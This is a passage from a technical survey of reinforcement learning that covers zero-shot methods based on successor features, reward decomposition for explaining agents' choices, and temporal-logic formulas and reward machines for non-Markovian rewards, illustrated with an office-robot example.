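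*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists several ways to make that choice. Autoencoders compress a state so that a network can reconstruct it, and contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish related examples from unrelated ones. Others on its list approximate a large table of state-to-state predictions with a few columns, or predict a compressed description of future states.

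The choice of factors determines which rewards the agent can represent. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, call this "the curse of φ". A learned list can leave out the ornament just as a designer's list can. Many methods also learn the factors before the successor features, so nothing ensures that the factors will be easy to predict over long periods.

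Forward-backward representations learn the factors and their successor features together, which avoids the separate first stage. They predict how often a policy will visit each later state, as Dayan's representation does, and approximate that prediction as the product of two lists of numbers. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the forward list as a summary of the agent's future from its present state and action, and the backward list as a summary of the possible routes to the later state. To get the weights for a specified reward, the agent multiplies each state's backward list by the reward there and averages over the data. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the forward list contains the successor features of factors made by rescaling and mixing the entries of the backward list.

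In theory, this can handle any reward, but lists of limited length can only approximate the visit predictions. Di Ventura and colleagues examined the consequences in a four-room grid with 104 states, small enough to calculate every error exactly. For the methods based on successor features, each factor indicated whether the agent was in a particular block of the grid. Smaller blocks let the factors represent more rewards, and eventually all of them. But generalized policy improvement then had to cover a larger space of weights with the same number of stored policies, so it lost more return. Universal successor features avoided this loss but made larger prediction errors. Forward-backward representations had no error in representing the reward, but they lost return because their factorisation was inexact. The total errors were similar in size across the methods.

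*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) learns the factors by training networks to predict one another's outputs. One network compresses the current state, another computes the factors, and a predictor estimates the successor features, which are the discounted totals of those factors, under many different policies. The networks could predict one another perfectly by always outputting zero, so training includes a penalty that keeps the entries of their outputs varied and uncorrelated. Given a reward function, the agent finds the weights by linear regression on examples of states and their rewards, the same calculation that recovers the office robot's weights from a log.

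The researchers tested the method on 65 tasks. On four simulated movement domains, where the maximum score was 1,000, it averaged 628.8 from camera images, compared with 456.2 for a forward-backward method and 582.4 for the best alternative, which the researchers had adapted from another purpose. The advantage almost disappeared when the agents received direct measurements of the body, with the method scoring 661.2 and the forward-backward method 648.2. On nine navigation and manipulation domains, the method performed about as well as the best alternative, but it mostly failed at some tasks, such as manipulating two cubes from images, where it succeeded 3% of the time. An agent may therefore be able to express a reward in terms of the learned factors and still not find a policy that earns it.

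### Factors that cover many rewards but have no meaning

These methods choose factors to cover a wide range of possible rewards. For a simplified version of their method, Bagatella and colleagues prove that predicting more accurately where policies lead lowers a bound on the worst error in evaluating policies, over all rewards up to a fixed size. Rewards that nobody would want count as much in this bound as rewards for delivering coffee. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes the backward list as a "task-agnostic basis", meaning a set of building blocks that favours no particular task. A person who wants to read or edit the reward instead needs a few factors that correspond to things people care about.

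The mathematics of successor features does not make the factors interpretable. The derivation of Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w requires only that the weights stay the same from step to step. Generalized policy improvement uses the resulting values, not the individual factors. A convex coverage set requires the reward to be linear in the factors, but the factors can be anything.

The names of the factors matter little, as the two routes show. If the factors are coffee plus mail and coffee minus mail, with the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 given earlier, route A has successor features of 1.40 and 0.22, and route B has 1.43 and −0.37. The routes' values are still 1.11 and 0.98, so the robot makes the same choice. The same is true of any reversible mixture of the factors, as long as the weights change to compensate.

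Even the distance between tasks in the second theorem depends on how one defines the factors. If the coffee factor counts 10 for each delivery instead of 1, and its weight is divided by 10, every reward stays the same. But the guaranteed limit on the robot's loss when the user's priorities change rises from about 14 to about 100. Barreto and colleagues leave open how to define factors so that nearby weights lead to similar behaviour.

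The zero-shot methods have the same freedom. Forward-backward training usually includes a term that makes the entries of the backward list uncorrelated and equal in size, because otherwise one could double the backward list and halve the forward list without changing any prediction. But the term still allows rotations, which mix the factors together, because rotating both lists in the same way changes no predictions and leaves the entries uncorrelated and equal in size. Bagatella and colleagues' penalty also allows rotations, since it depends only on products between whole lists of factors. Two training runs could therefore produce agents that behave identically even though the third factor in one is a mixture of all the factors in the other.

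An office worker could still use such an agent by labelling some states with rewards, including one with a broken ornament, and letting the regression find the weights. But the weights would be hard to check. The original list has a −2 next to "ornament broken", while the learned list might spread that penalty over 50 numbers, each of which also affects the value of coffee and mail.

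## Splitting one given reward into parts

An agent that keeps separate values for coffee, mail and the ornament can use them to show an office worker why it chose one route over another. Research on such explanations usually deals with the parts of a reward. A part is one term of the weighted sum, which is a factor multiplied by its weight. The parts are known if the designer wrote the reward as a sum, but if the reward comes as a single number, an algorithm has to find a way to divide it.

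### A value for each part

The value of part i, Q_i(s, a), is factor i's successor feature multiplied by its weight, so the parts' values add up to the action value Q(s, a). One neural network can compute them all, with a separate output for each part. The agent adds the outputs and takes the action with the highest total.

The parts' values must all be calculated for the same future behaviour. If the robot's coffee value is calculated for the fastest route to the coffee, and its mail value for the fastest route to the mail, the values are 0.81 and 0.45 with the original weights. Their total of 1.26 is more than the robot can earn on any route. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, avoid this by estimating every part's value on the assumption that the next action will be the one with the highest total value.

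Learning several values is also harder than learning one. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues adapted a standard algorithm that trains two networks and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating. Taking the lower estimate for each part makes the total too low. If one network gives 0.8 for coffee and 0.4 for mail, and the other gives 0.7 and 0.5, both totals are 1.2, but the lower estimates add to 1.1. They therefore used all the estimates from whichever network had the lower total. They also added a method for reconciling conflicting updates from different parts. Across eight simulated control tasks, the version without these changes did clearly worse than the original algorithm, while the version with both did slightly better than the original, though its scores varied more.

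### Comparing two actions part by part

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use these values to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. A reward difference explanation lists, for each part, the value of the chosen action a minus the value of the alternative b:

Δ_i = Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, b).

Under the original weights, the robot chooses route A over route B because the earlier coffee outweighs the later mail. The difference (A minus B) is +0.279 for coffee, −0.155 for mail and 0 for the ornament, which gives A a net advantage of 0.124.

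With many parts, such a list becomes hard to read. A minimal sufficient explanation includes only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Suppose the robot's reward also has parts for saving battery and keeping the corridor clear, and route A is better by 0.10 on the first and 0.05 on the second. Route A's only disadvantage is 0.155 for mail. The coffee advantage alone outweighs it, so the explanation includes only coffee. If the weight on mail were 1 instead of 0.5, the disadvantage would be 0.310, and the explanation would have to include both coffee and battery, which total 0.379.

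The differences describe what the agent expects, and its expectations can be wrong or hard to interpret. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a robot arm has to pick up cubes in a set order of colours. It prefers a blue cube, worth 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, to a red cube worth 0.017 and 0.745. The explanation is that the blue cube scores higher on colour and lower on shape. But both objects are cubes, so the difference in shape value must come from what the robot expects to pick up later or from an error in its estimates, not from their shapes. Lu and colleagues also passed these numbers to a language model so that people could ask questions about them. Their prompt gives the shape difference as −0.279, although the two values imply −0.229. Checking that the differences add up to the difference in total value would have revealed the mismatch.

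### Large values with little influence

Lu and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, which names the part with the highest value for the chosen action, but it can mislead. Suppose the designer replaces "ornament broken" with "ornament intact", worth 2 on every step, and the robot works indefinitely. With γ = 0.9, an intact ornament is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 on either route, far more than the coffee. The simpler explanation would be that the robot took route A for the sake of the ornament. The reward difference explanation correctly gives the ornament a difference of 0.

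MacGlashan and colleagues address the same problem by measuring a part's influence, which is how far the agent's preferred action would move without that part. To save computation, they compare the direction in which training would push the action with and without the part. In one run of a simulated two-legged walker, the reward for moving forward had the most influence except at two points, where the penalty for falling had more. At the first, the walker was at the edge of a pit. At the second, it was stuck at an obstacle, where the penalty made it prefer standing still to risking a fall. The researchers suggest that if the obstacle is passable, the agent may need to explore more, a remedy they could not have identified from the total value alone.

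### Whether the explanations help people

Methods that explain an action by its expected rewards usually use reward decomposition. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers ten such works, and eight of them decompose the reward. Fewer studies have tested whether this helps people understand agents better.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two such studies with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. After screening, 127 people judged agents driving on a simulated highway and 159 judged agents playing Pacman. The agents had different priorities; one driver, for example, received a reward of 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. For each pair of reward parts, participants had to say which one the agent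 prioritized, or that it was indifferent.

Some participants watched short videos of the agent, and others saw still images with a bar chart of the value of each part. Within each group, some saw randomly chosen scenes and others saw moments that an algorithm had picked because the agent's choice mattered most there. The bars significantly improved accuracy in both games, whereas picking important moments helped on its own only in Pacman. The bars made a large difference in the hardest comparisons. For the driver that earned 8 for speed and 5 for lane changes, participants with bars answered correctly 55% of the time when they saw important moments and 44% when they saw random ones. Without bars, they answered correctly 26% and 18% of the time, below the one in three expected from guessing. However, people who saw the bars were no more confident in their answers and hardly more satisfied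 with the explanations.

These studies suggest that people can read an agent's priorities from its part values, but they did not test whether reward difference explanations help people predict what an agent will do or notice when it is wrong. Neither study displayed the differences between two actions, and in Pacman, participants saw bars only for the action the agent chose. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the bars too well, since it asked about priorities and the bars display something close to priorities. In Pacman, the researchers had also worked out the correct answers partly by looking at the agents' values, which are what the bars show. The participants with bars saw images instead of videos, so the bars were not the only difference between the groups.

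### Finding the parts automatically

All of this requires someone to supply the parts. In *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, Grimm and Singh (2019) instead train a network to split a single reward R into n parts that add up to R. That requirement is too weak to be useful on its own, because two trivial splits always meet it without providing any information that wasn't already in R. One gives every part an equal share, R/n. The other puts the whole reward in the first part and leaves the rest at zero.

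To rule these out, Grimm and Singh use two criteria. The policy that best collects one part should collect as little as possible of the others, and no part should be empty. Let U_i(π_j) be the expected discounted amount of part i that an agent collects when it follows π_j, the best policy for part j. The score of a split, averaged over starting states, is

J = (sum of U_i(π_i) over all parts) − (sum of U_i(π_j) over all pairs with i ≠ j).

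The first sum rewards parts that their own policies can collect, and the second penalises collecting other parts along the way.

For example, suppose coffee and mail are both worth 1 and the robot has time to deliver only one of them, on its third step. Either delivery is worth 0.81. If coffee is one part and mail the other, each policy collects 0.81 of its own part and nothing of the other, so J = 1.62. If each part gets an equal share of the reward, any delivery adds 0.405 to each part, both sums equal 0.81 and J = 0. If the first part gets the whole reward, its policy collects 0.81. The second part is empty, so any behaviour is equally good for it. J = 0.81 if the second part's policy stays put, and less if it delivers something. The split into coffee and mail has the highest J of the three.

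### The softmax split and the training loop

The network has one output F_i(s) for each part, and a softmax function turns these outputs into shares of the reward:

R_i(s) = R(s) × e^(F_i(s)) / (e^(F_1(s)) + ... + e^(F_n(s))).

The shares are positive and add up to 1, so the parts always add up to R. With two parts and outputs of 2 and 0, the first part gets about 88% of the reward and the second 12%.

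This formula also forces every part to have the same sign as the total. When the office robot delivers coffee and breaks the ornament on the same step, it earns 1 − 2 = −1. The softmax can divide −1 into two smaller penalties, but it can't recover a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2. If a bonus and a penalty cancel exactly, every part gets 0.

The best policy for each part depends on the split, and the score of the split depends on those policies, so Grimm and Singh train the split and the policies together. In each episode, the agent follows the policy for one randomly chosen part and stores what happens. Each policy then learns from the stored steps, using the current version of its own part as the reward. Next, the algorithm returns the environment to a sample of stored states, runs every policy for ten steps from each state, and adds up how much of each part the policy collects. It then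 adjusts the splitting network to raise J, and the cycle repeats. This requires an environment that can restart from any chosen state, which is easy in a video game but not in a real setting such as an office.

### Results on the grid and three Atari games

The simplest test was a 5×5 grid with a reward in each corner. Reaching a corner moved the agent to a random square. With two parts, the method assigned half of the grid to each. With three, it put the two top corners in one part and gave each bottom corner its own part. With four, every corner had its own part.

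Some runs collapsed into trivial or nearly trivial splits. In one four-part run, all four corners ended up in one part. In another, three corners shared a part, the fourth had its own, and two parts were empty. This can happen when a part shrinks to zero before its policy has learned to collect any reward, because nothing then makes it grow again. Grimm and Singh reduced the problem by giving more weight in J to the part whose own policy was collecting the least reward from it. The collapsed runs also had lower scores, so researchers can use the score to identify them after training.

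The researchers then split the rewards of three Atari games (the shooting game Assault, Pacman and the submarine game Seaquest) into two, three, five and eight parts. To see what the parts represented, they let an agent play at random and plotted its position, or its laser's position in Assault, each time a part gave a reward. The parts mostly corresponded to different regions of the screen, most clearly when there were few of them. But the plots recorded only position, so they could not have shown other kinds of division, such as by type of enemy.

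Each reward went almost entirely to one part. Average scores ranged from 0.940 to 0.995 on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one part gets everything). These scores rule out the equal split, but not the split that puts everything in one part.

In a further test, a new agent picked one of the learned policies at each step and took the action that policy recommended. In Seaquest and Assault, it learned faster than an ordinary agent but ended with lower scores. When the researchers changed the games to give rewards only in one region of the screen, the new agent again learned faster and ended with comparable scores. Results in Pacman were less consistent. The altered games favour this method because its parts already divide the screen into regions.

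For every experiment, Grimm and Singh trained four splits and kept the one with the highest score. They averaged later results over four runs, but all four used that split, so the averages don't show how much the splits varied. They also chose the number of parts by hand. The score is hard to use for choosing this number because it sums more terms when there are more parts.

### Separately collectable and meaningful

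The criterion measures whether an agent can collect one part of the reward without the others, which depends on the layout of the world as well as on what the rewards are for. If the mailroom is next to the coffee machine, so that every coffee run also delivers the mail, the criterion gives no reason to put coffee and mail in different parts, although the office worker thinks of them as different things. If the robot delivers coffee to two distant wings of the building, the method would tend to split the coffee reward into two parts, although the worker thinks of it as one thing.

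The grid shows the same dependence on layout. All four corners give the same kind of reward and differ only in position. Because the grid is symmetric, dividing it into top and bottom halves should score as well as dividing it into left and right, so the choice between them depends on chance in training. The method also scores a split using only the next ten steps. Two rewards thirty steps apart will therefore seem independent even if any good policy eventually collects both. This probably makes the parts correspond even more closely to regions of the screen.

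Grimm and Singh prove that if a part's own policy collects more of that part's reward than another part's policy does, the two policies must spend their time in somewhat different states. The guarantee is weak, because with their discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, an advantage of 1 guarantees a difference of only 0.005 between the two patterns of visits, on a scale from 0 to 1. Visiting different places is also not evidence that the parts have different purposes.

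Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that doesn't need to restart the environment from chosen states. Their agent predicts a probability distribution for the return from each part and combines these into a distribution for the total return. Training encourages the best actions for different parts to lead to different distributions of total return. In Seaquest, one of two parts gave reward mainly when the submarine surfaced to deliver rescued divers and refill its oxygen, and the other when it shot sharks. A person might well choose the same two parts. But surfacing and shooting also happen at different depths, so this example can't show whether the method split the reward by purpose or by place.

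Parts can depend on each other even when an agent can pursue them separately. When Lin and colleagues ran a policy that pursued only the part for shooting sharks, the submarine soon ran out of oxygen. To keep shooting sharks, an agent must also do what the other part rewards. On the six Atari games they tested, their agent outperformed Rainbow, a strong agent that uses a single reward. The split may have helped learning, but better scores don't show that people can interpret the parts.

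### Feature weights on the Taxi task

*VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) splits the value of a state, rather than the reward itself, into interpretable parts. The test environment is Taxi, where an agent has to pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place. The method estimates each state's value as a weighted sum of 19 yes-or-no features, such as "passenger in taxi". A second version also gives weights to pairs of features.

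The agent earns a bonus when it moves to a state with a higher estimated value. If Φ(s) is the estimate, the bonus for moving from s to s' is γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ of the first state, which is the same whatever the agent does. If the estimate is fixed, the bonuses can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

An ordinary agent learned the task in 8 of 10 runs, the weighted sum in all 10, and the version with pairs in 9. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance. The ordinary agent took an average of 718 training epochs to reach the highest reward threshold, the weighted sum took 736, and the version with pairs took 660.

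"Passenger in taxi" received the highest weight, which Kim and colleagues interpret as the discovery of a subgoal. This is plausible, but the weight then reflects progress rather than what the designer rewards. Similarly, "carrying coffee" would get a high weight in the office robot's value estimate because a delivery usually follows, even though carrying it earns no reward.

Comparing weights across groups of features is also risky here. The 19 features cover the taxi's row (5), its column (5), the passenger's location (5) and the destination (4), and exactly one feature in each group is true at any time. Adding 10 to every row weight and subtracting 10 from every passenger weight would leave the value of every state unchanged, but "passenger in taxi" might no longer have the highest weight. Comparisons are safe only within a group, such as between the weights for a passenger in the taxi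 and a passenger waiting at a stand.

### Asking a language model to split the code

If the reward is a computer program, a language model can read it and propose named parts. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this as one step in answering questions about an agent. A language model identifies the meaningful components of the reward code and rewrites the code to return each one separately. If the new code fails to run, another language model diagnoses the error and sends instructions for fixing it. The system then simulates the agent's future actions and shows the expected reward from each part over time.

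The researchers tested the method on a controller that pumps water between four tanks to keep the two lower ones at target levels. At one point, the explanation was that the controller first concentrated on the second tank's level and later brought both tanks closer to their targets. But the language model only had to recognise and name terms that the designer had already written. The reward was a sum of three penalties: one for each lower tank's distance from its target, and a small one for abrupt changes in pumping.

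The accuracy figures for TalkToAgent cover steps other than splitting the reward. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions, and a separate test checked whether the system could write alternative control policies. It is still unclear how well a language model can split a reward that isn't already a clear sum of terms. If the reward comes from a neural network trained on people's ratings, the code contains no terms to name. A basic check that the new parts add up to the original reward on every step would catch many coding errors, but both of Grimm and Singh's trivial splits would pass it.

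## Rewards attached to temporal-logic formulas

Suppose the office worker reads the mail over coffee, so delivering mail earns a reward of 1 if coffee has already arrived and 0 otherwise. Delivering coffee alone earns 0. No weighted sum of the robot's factors can express this reward, because the factors describe only the current step. Adding a factor for "coffee and mail delivered together" made it possible to reward simultaneous delivery, but that factor doesn't help here because the two deliveries happen on different steps.

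The robot needs a factor that depends on what has happened so far. Designers can write such factors in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events.

### Tasks that no step-by-step reward expresses

A reward is called Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs. For each, it proves that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works.

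For example, an agent on a grid might be required to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable, but if the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others.

A smaller example, also adapted from theirs, shows why. The office robot passes two junctions on every trip and can turn left or right at each. The designer accepts left then right, or right then left, but not the same turn twice. If both acceptable policies are optimal, left and right must be equally good at each junction, so turning left twice is also optimal. If the state also records the robot's last turn, the designer can fix this by giving a reward of 1 for turning the other way.

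Abel and colleagues also developed an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or establishes that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the proportion of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose tasks at random, so these proportions don't show how often Markov rewards fail to express a task in practice.

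Other ways of specifying objectives also have limits. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 of them, checking for all 289 ordered pairs whether the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. Five of the 17 can each express a task that the others cannot: temporal logic, reward machines (described below), rewards averaged over an endless run, rewards with an added term for how a policy spreads its choices, and nonlinear functions of the expected return.

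A temporal-logic formula is either true or false of a run. If nothing is random, each policy produces one run and scores 0 or 1, so a single formula can't rank three policies in strict order. Adding up the rewards of several formulas avoids this particular limit.

With reward machines, a small change in a policy can only make a small change in its expected discounted reward. Suppose a policy breaks the ornament with probability 0.001 on each step. In an endless run, the policy is certain to break it eventually, so its probability of satisfying "never break the ornament" is 0, compared with 1 for a policy that never takes the risk. But with γ = 0.9 and a weight of −2, the expected discounted penalty is only about 0.02.

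Some of the 17 formalisms can express everything that those ranked below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these more expressive formalisms is practical to optimise in general. They advise choosing a formalism to suit the task.

### Propositions, traces and operators

A proposition is a statement that is true or false at each step. For example, "coffee" is true on a step when the robot delivers coffee. A trace lists the propositions that are true at each step. If the robot delivers coffee on its second step and mail on its fourth, the trace is { }, {coffee}, { }, {mail}.

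Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, combines propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and operators that refer to later steps. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) takes "next" and "until" as the basic temporal operators and defines the others in terms of them.

| Operator | When it is true at a given step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | There is a next step, and p is true there | X mail: mail arrives on the next step |
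| p U q (until) | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that | ¬mail U coffee: coffee arrives, and no mail arrives before it |
| F p (eventually) | p is true now or at some later step | F coffee: coffee arrives at some point |
| G p (always) | p is true now and at every later step | G ¬broken: the ornament never breaks |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step. "Eventually coffee, and afterwards mail" becomes

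F(coffee ∧ X F mail).

The X requires the mail to arrive on a later step than the coffee. Without it, delivering both at once would also satisfy the formula.

A formula is evaluated on the finite trace so far, so its truth value can change as the run continues. F coffee is false until the first delivery and true from then on, while G ¬broken stays true unless the ornament breaks, after which it is false for the rest of the run.

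### A reward for each formula

In 1996, Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove proposed describing a reward as a set of pairs, each consisting of a formula and a number. At each step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the run so far. This is a weighted sum in which the factor φ_i is 1 if the run so far satisfies formula i and 0 otherwise. The reward is still linear in its factors, and the formulas express any dependence on order or timing.

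Their formulas look backwards from the current step, so the office worker's rule becomes "mail now, and coffee at some earlier step". *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) lists other patterns this language can express. A designer can reward only the first delivery, reward deliveries at most once every k steps, or reward coffee only if it arrives within k steps of a request.

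Thiébaux and colleagues use forward-looking formulas with a special symbol meaning "the agent receives the reward now". This lets a planning algorithm work out, as it searches, which parts of the history matter, without first listing every possible situation. But the language is harder to read, because whether the agent receives a reward depends on whether the formula as a whole requires that symbol to be true.

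Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, keep the pairs of formulas and rewards but use a more expressive logic that adds regular expressions to LTLf. Regular expressions describe patterns built from sequences, alternatives and repetition. One of their examples requires a robot to get permission each time before it enters a restricted area. The extended logic can also express "an even number of steps, all with the light on", which the 1996 language cannot. Neither language can require equal numbers of steps to the left and to the right, because that requires a count with no upper limit.

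### From a formula to an automaton

Standard reinforcement-learning methods assume a Markov reward, so they can't use these formulas directly. The solution is to turn each formula into a finite automaton, a device that moves between a fixed number of states as events occur.

The automaton for "eventually coffee, and afterwards mail" needs only three states: waiting for coffee, waiting for mail, and done. Coffee moves the automaton from the first state to the second, and a later mail delivery moves it to the third, where it stays. Every other event leaves the state unchanged. The formula is true of the run so far exactly when the automaton is in the third state, so this state is called accepting.

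| Step | Event | Automaton state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail delivered | Waiting for coffee |
| 2 | Coffee delivered | Waiting for mail |
| 3 | Nothing | Waiting for mail |
| 4 | Mail delivered | Done |

The first mail delivery has no effect because it comes before the coffee.

Brafman and colleagues describe an algorithm that builds such an automaton from any formula in their logic. After each possible event, it computes what the rest of the run must satisfy. At the start, this requirement is the whole formula. After coffee arrives, only "eventually mail" remains, and after mail follows, nothing does. Different histories that leave the same requirement can share a state. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but they say that the automata are usually manageable in practice.

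The last step is to combine the automaton with the environment. Each combined state consists of an ordinary state, such as the robot's position, and the automaton's state. The robot's actions change its position with the same probabilities as before, and the automaton updates according to what happened. The reward is now Markov because it can depend on the automaton's state as well as the robot's position and action. Delivering mail earns 0 in the automaton state where coffee is due next, and 1 in the state where mail is due next.

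Any standard method can then find a policy. Brafman and colleagues prove that the combined problem gives every run the same rewards as the original formulas, so both have the same optimal policies.

### Repeated rewards

In this scheme, the agent receives a formula's reward at every step where the formula is true of the run so far. "Eventually coffee, and afterwards mail" remains true once the robot has satisfied it, so the robot receives a reward of 1 on that step and every later step. On route A, where the mail arrives on the sixth step, a single reward would be worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the run never ends, the repeated reward is worth ten times as much, about 5.9.

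Whether the delivery reward is received once or repeatedly can change the robot's behaviour, even if the designer assigns the same values, 1 for delivery and −2 for breaking the ornament. Suppose a shortcut lets the robot finish on its third step instead of its sixth but breaks the ornament on the second, incurring the penalty once. If the robot receives the delivery reward only once, the shortcut is worth 0.81 − 1.8 = −0.99, and the robot keeps to route A. If the reward repeats, the shortcut is worth 8.1 − 1.8 = 6.3, compared with 5.9 for route A, and the robot breaks the ornament.

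To give the reward once, the designer can write a formula that is true only on the step that first completes the sequence. The automaton then needs a fourth state, for runs that completed the sequence earlier.

Brafman and colleagues also give the example of a formula requiring that coffee eventually follows every request. A run with no requests satisfies it, so a robot that does nothing receives the reward at every step until someone asks for coffee. A robot that could stop people from asking would keep receiving it.

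Brafman and colleagues also describe a version that evaluates the formulas only once, when the agent chooses to stop. This removes the repetition, but the agent gets no feedback until the end of the run, which makes learning harder.

### Combining several formulas

Each new formula adds its own automaton. "The ornament never breaks" needs two states, intact and broken. Together with the three states for coffee and mail, that gives six combinations, so a world with 20 ordinary states becomes one with 120.

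Six is an upper limit, because some combinations may be impossible. If the second formula is "eventually coffee", its automaton also has two states, but only three of the six combinations can occur. For instance, the robot can't be waiting for mail if no coffee has arrived.

Brafman and colleagues prove that if each automaton is as small as possible, no smaller combined automaton could keep track of which formulas are true. A designer can therefore add a formula without rebuilding the rest. But ten independent two-state formulas can still give 1,024 combinations, and even a single formula can need many states. Rewarding the robot whenever it delivered coffee exactly ten steps ago takes about 1,000 states, because the automaton has to record whether coffee arrived on each of the last ten steps. Thiébaux and colleagues' method saves computation by constructing only the combinations that the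 search reaches.

### Reward machines

A designer can also write the automaton directly. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines for this purpose in 2018. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward machine as a finite set of states, a rule for moving between them according to which propositions are true, and a numerical reward for each move. A separate labelling function determines which propositions are true in each state of the environment.

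Because a reward machine attaches rewards to moves between states, three states are enough to give a single reward for coffee followed by mail. The designer sets the reward for moving from "waiting for mail" to "done" to 1 and every other reward to 0. The designer can also reward intermediate steps, for example by giving 0.3 for the coffee and 0.7 for the mail. This gives the robot earlier feedback but changes the task, because coffee alone now has value.

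Olivieri and colleagues point out that the automaton for a single formula is a simple kind of reward machine. Conversely, the logic of Brafman and colleagues can express the pattern "the run has just made this move", so a reward machine of this kind corresponds to a set of formula–reward pairs, with one formula for each move.

The pairs are easier to read than a reward machine, however. Suppose a reward machine covers both the deliveries and the ornament, and the robot completes the delivery sequence on the same step as it breaks the ornament. The machine contains only the total reward for that step, −1, while the pairs show that this is the sum of 1 for the deliveries and −2 for the ornament.

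### Reward machines written by language models

Writing a reward machine and its labelling function takes expertise, and researchers have begun to use language models for this. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a description of the task and a picture of the environment. The model writes a reward machine, with a short instruction for each state, such as "pick up a blue key", and Python code that detects each event. A second model criticises the result over several rounds, and a person can correct it. The agent receives the current state's instruction in numerical form, so it can reuse what it learned from similar instructions in other tasks.

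On three difficult puzzles involving keys and doors, an agent with machines written by GPT-4o earned nearly the maximum reward, while the comparison agents made no progress. In a game resembling Minecraft, the agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, whereas an agent rewarded only for the diamond made little progress. Each result is an average over three runs. The comparisons don't separate the effect of tracking progress from the effect of intermediate rewards, since the machines provided both.

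In another experiment, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once. With both the rewards and the instructions, it still performed well as they added tasks. With only the rewards, it could learn several tasks but struggled because it lacked information about which step to work on. With only the instructions, its performance fell quickly.

### Detecting events in images

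Detection code usually needs access to a simulator's inner workings, which a robot in an office doesn't have. Parac and colleagues instead use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to decide which propositions are true. A language model first writes the propositions and the reward machine from a description of the task. In 120 runs on 12 tasks, 114 of the machines were equivalent to expert-written ones, and the other six were malformed.

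Because the vision-language model makes mistakes, the agent assigns a probability to each machine state and updates the probabilities after every image. For example, suppose the office robot's detector reports coffee on 90% of the steps when coffee arrives and on 5% of the steps when it doesn't, and that coffee arrives on 10% of steps. After a report of coffee, the probability that it really arrived is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%. If the machine gives 0.3 for coffee, the robot receives 0.2, the increase in its expected total reward. The update also uses known constraints, such as that a locked drawer can't be open.

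Parac and colleagues tested the method on a grid, a simulated robot arm and a three-dimensional game. It beat three methods without reward machines on all 12 tasks. Two of those methods used the vision-language model to judge the whole task. With the new method, the robot arm put a cube in a drawer in 87% of attempts, compared with at most 6% for the other methods. However, experts wrote the propositions and reward machines for these experiments, so the experiments didn't test the whole process from description to behaviour.

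Detection errors also reduced success on some tasks. When the arm had to close a drawer and a window and lock both, it succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% with correct ones. This was the only task that required recognising a closed drawer and window, which the model did least reliably. Tracking probabilities helped when the labels were unreliable. When the task was to open the drawer and window, the agent succeeded 98% of the time with probabilities and 59% when it treated every label as correct. In the three-dimensional game, correct labels made little difference. Success rates ranged from 56% to 93% with the model's labels and from 58% to 93% with correct ones, so most of the remaining failures had other causes.

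### Formulas that contain measurements

Olivieri and colleagues avoid a separate labelling function by putting the measurements in the formula. In one of their examples, a warehouse robot has to reach a particular object that weighs less than 10. An ordinary LTLf formula would use a single proposition, and a programmer would write code to determine when it is true. Their version states the condition itself:

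(x − x_o)² + (y − y_o)² < r² ∧ i = H123 ∧ weight < 10,

where (x, y) is the robot's position, (x_o, y_o) is the object's position, r is the permitted distance and i is the object's identifier. A general-purpose solver checks whether the condition is true at each step. To define a new task, the user writes a new formula or changes the numbers.

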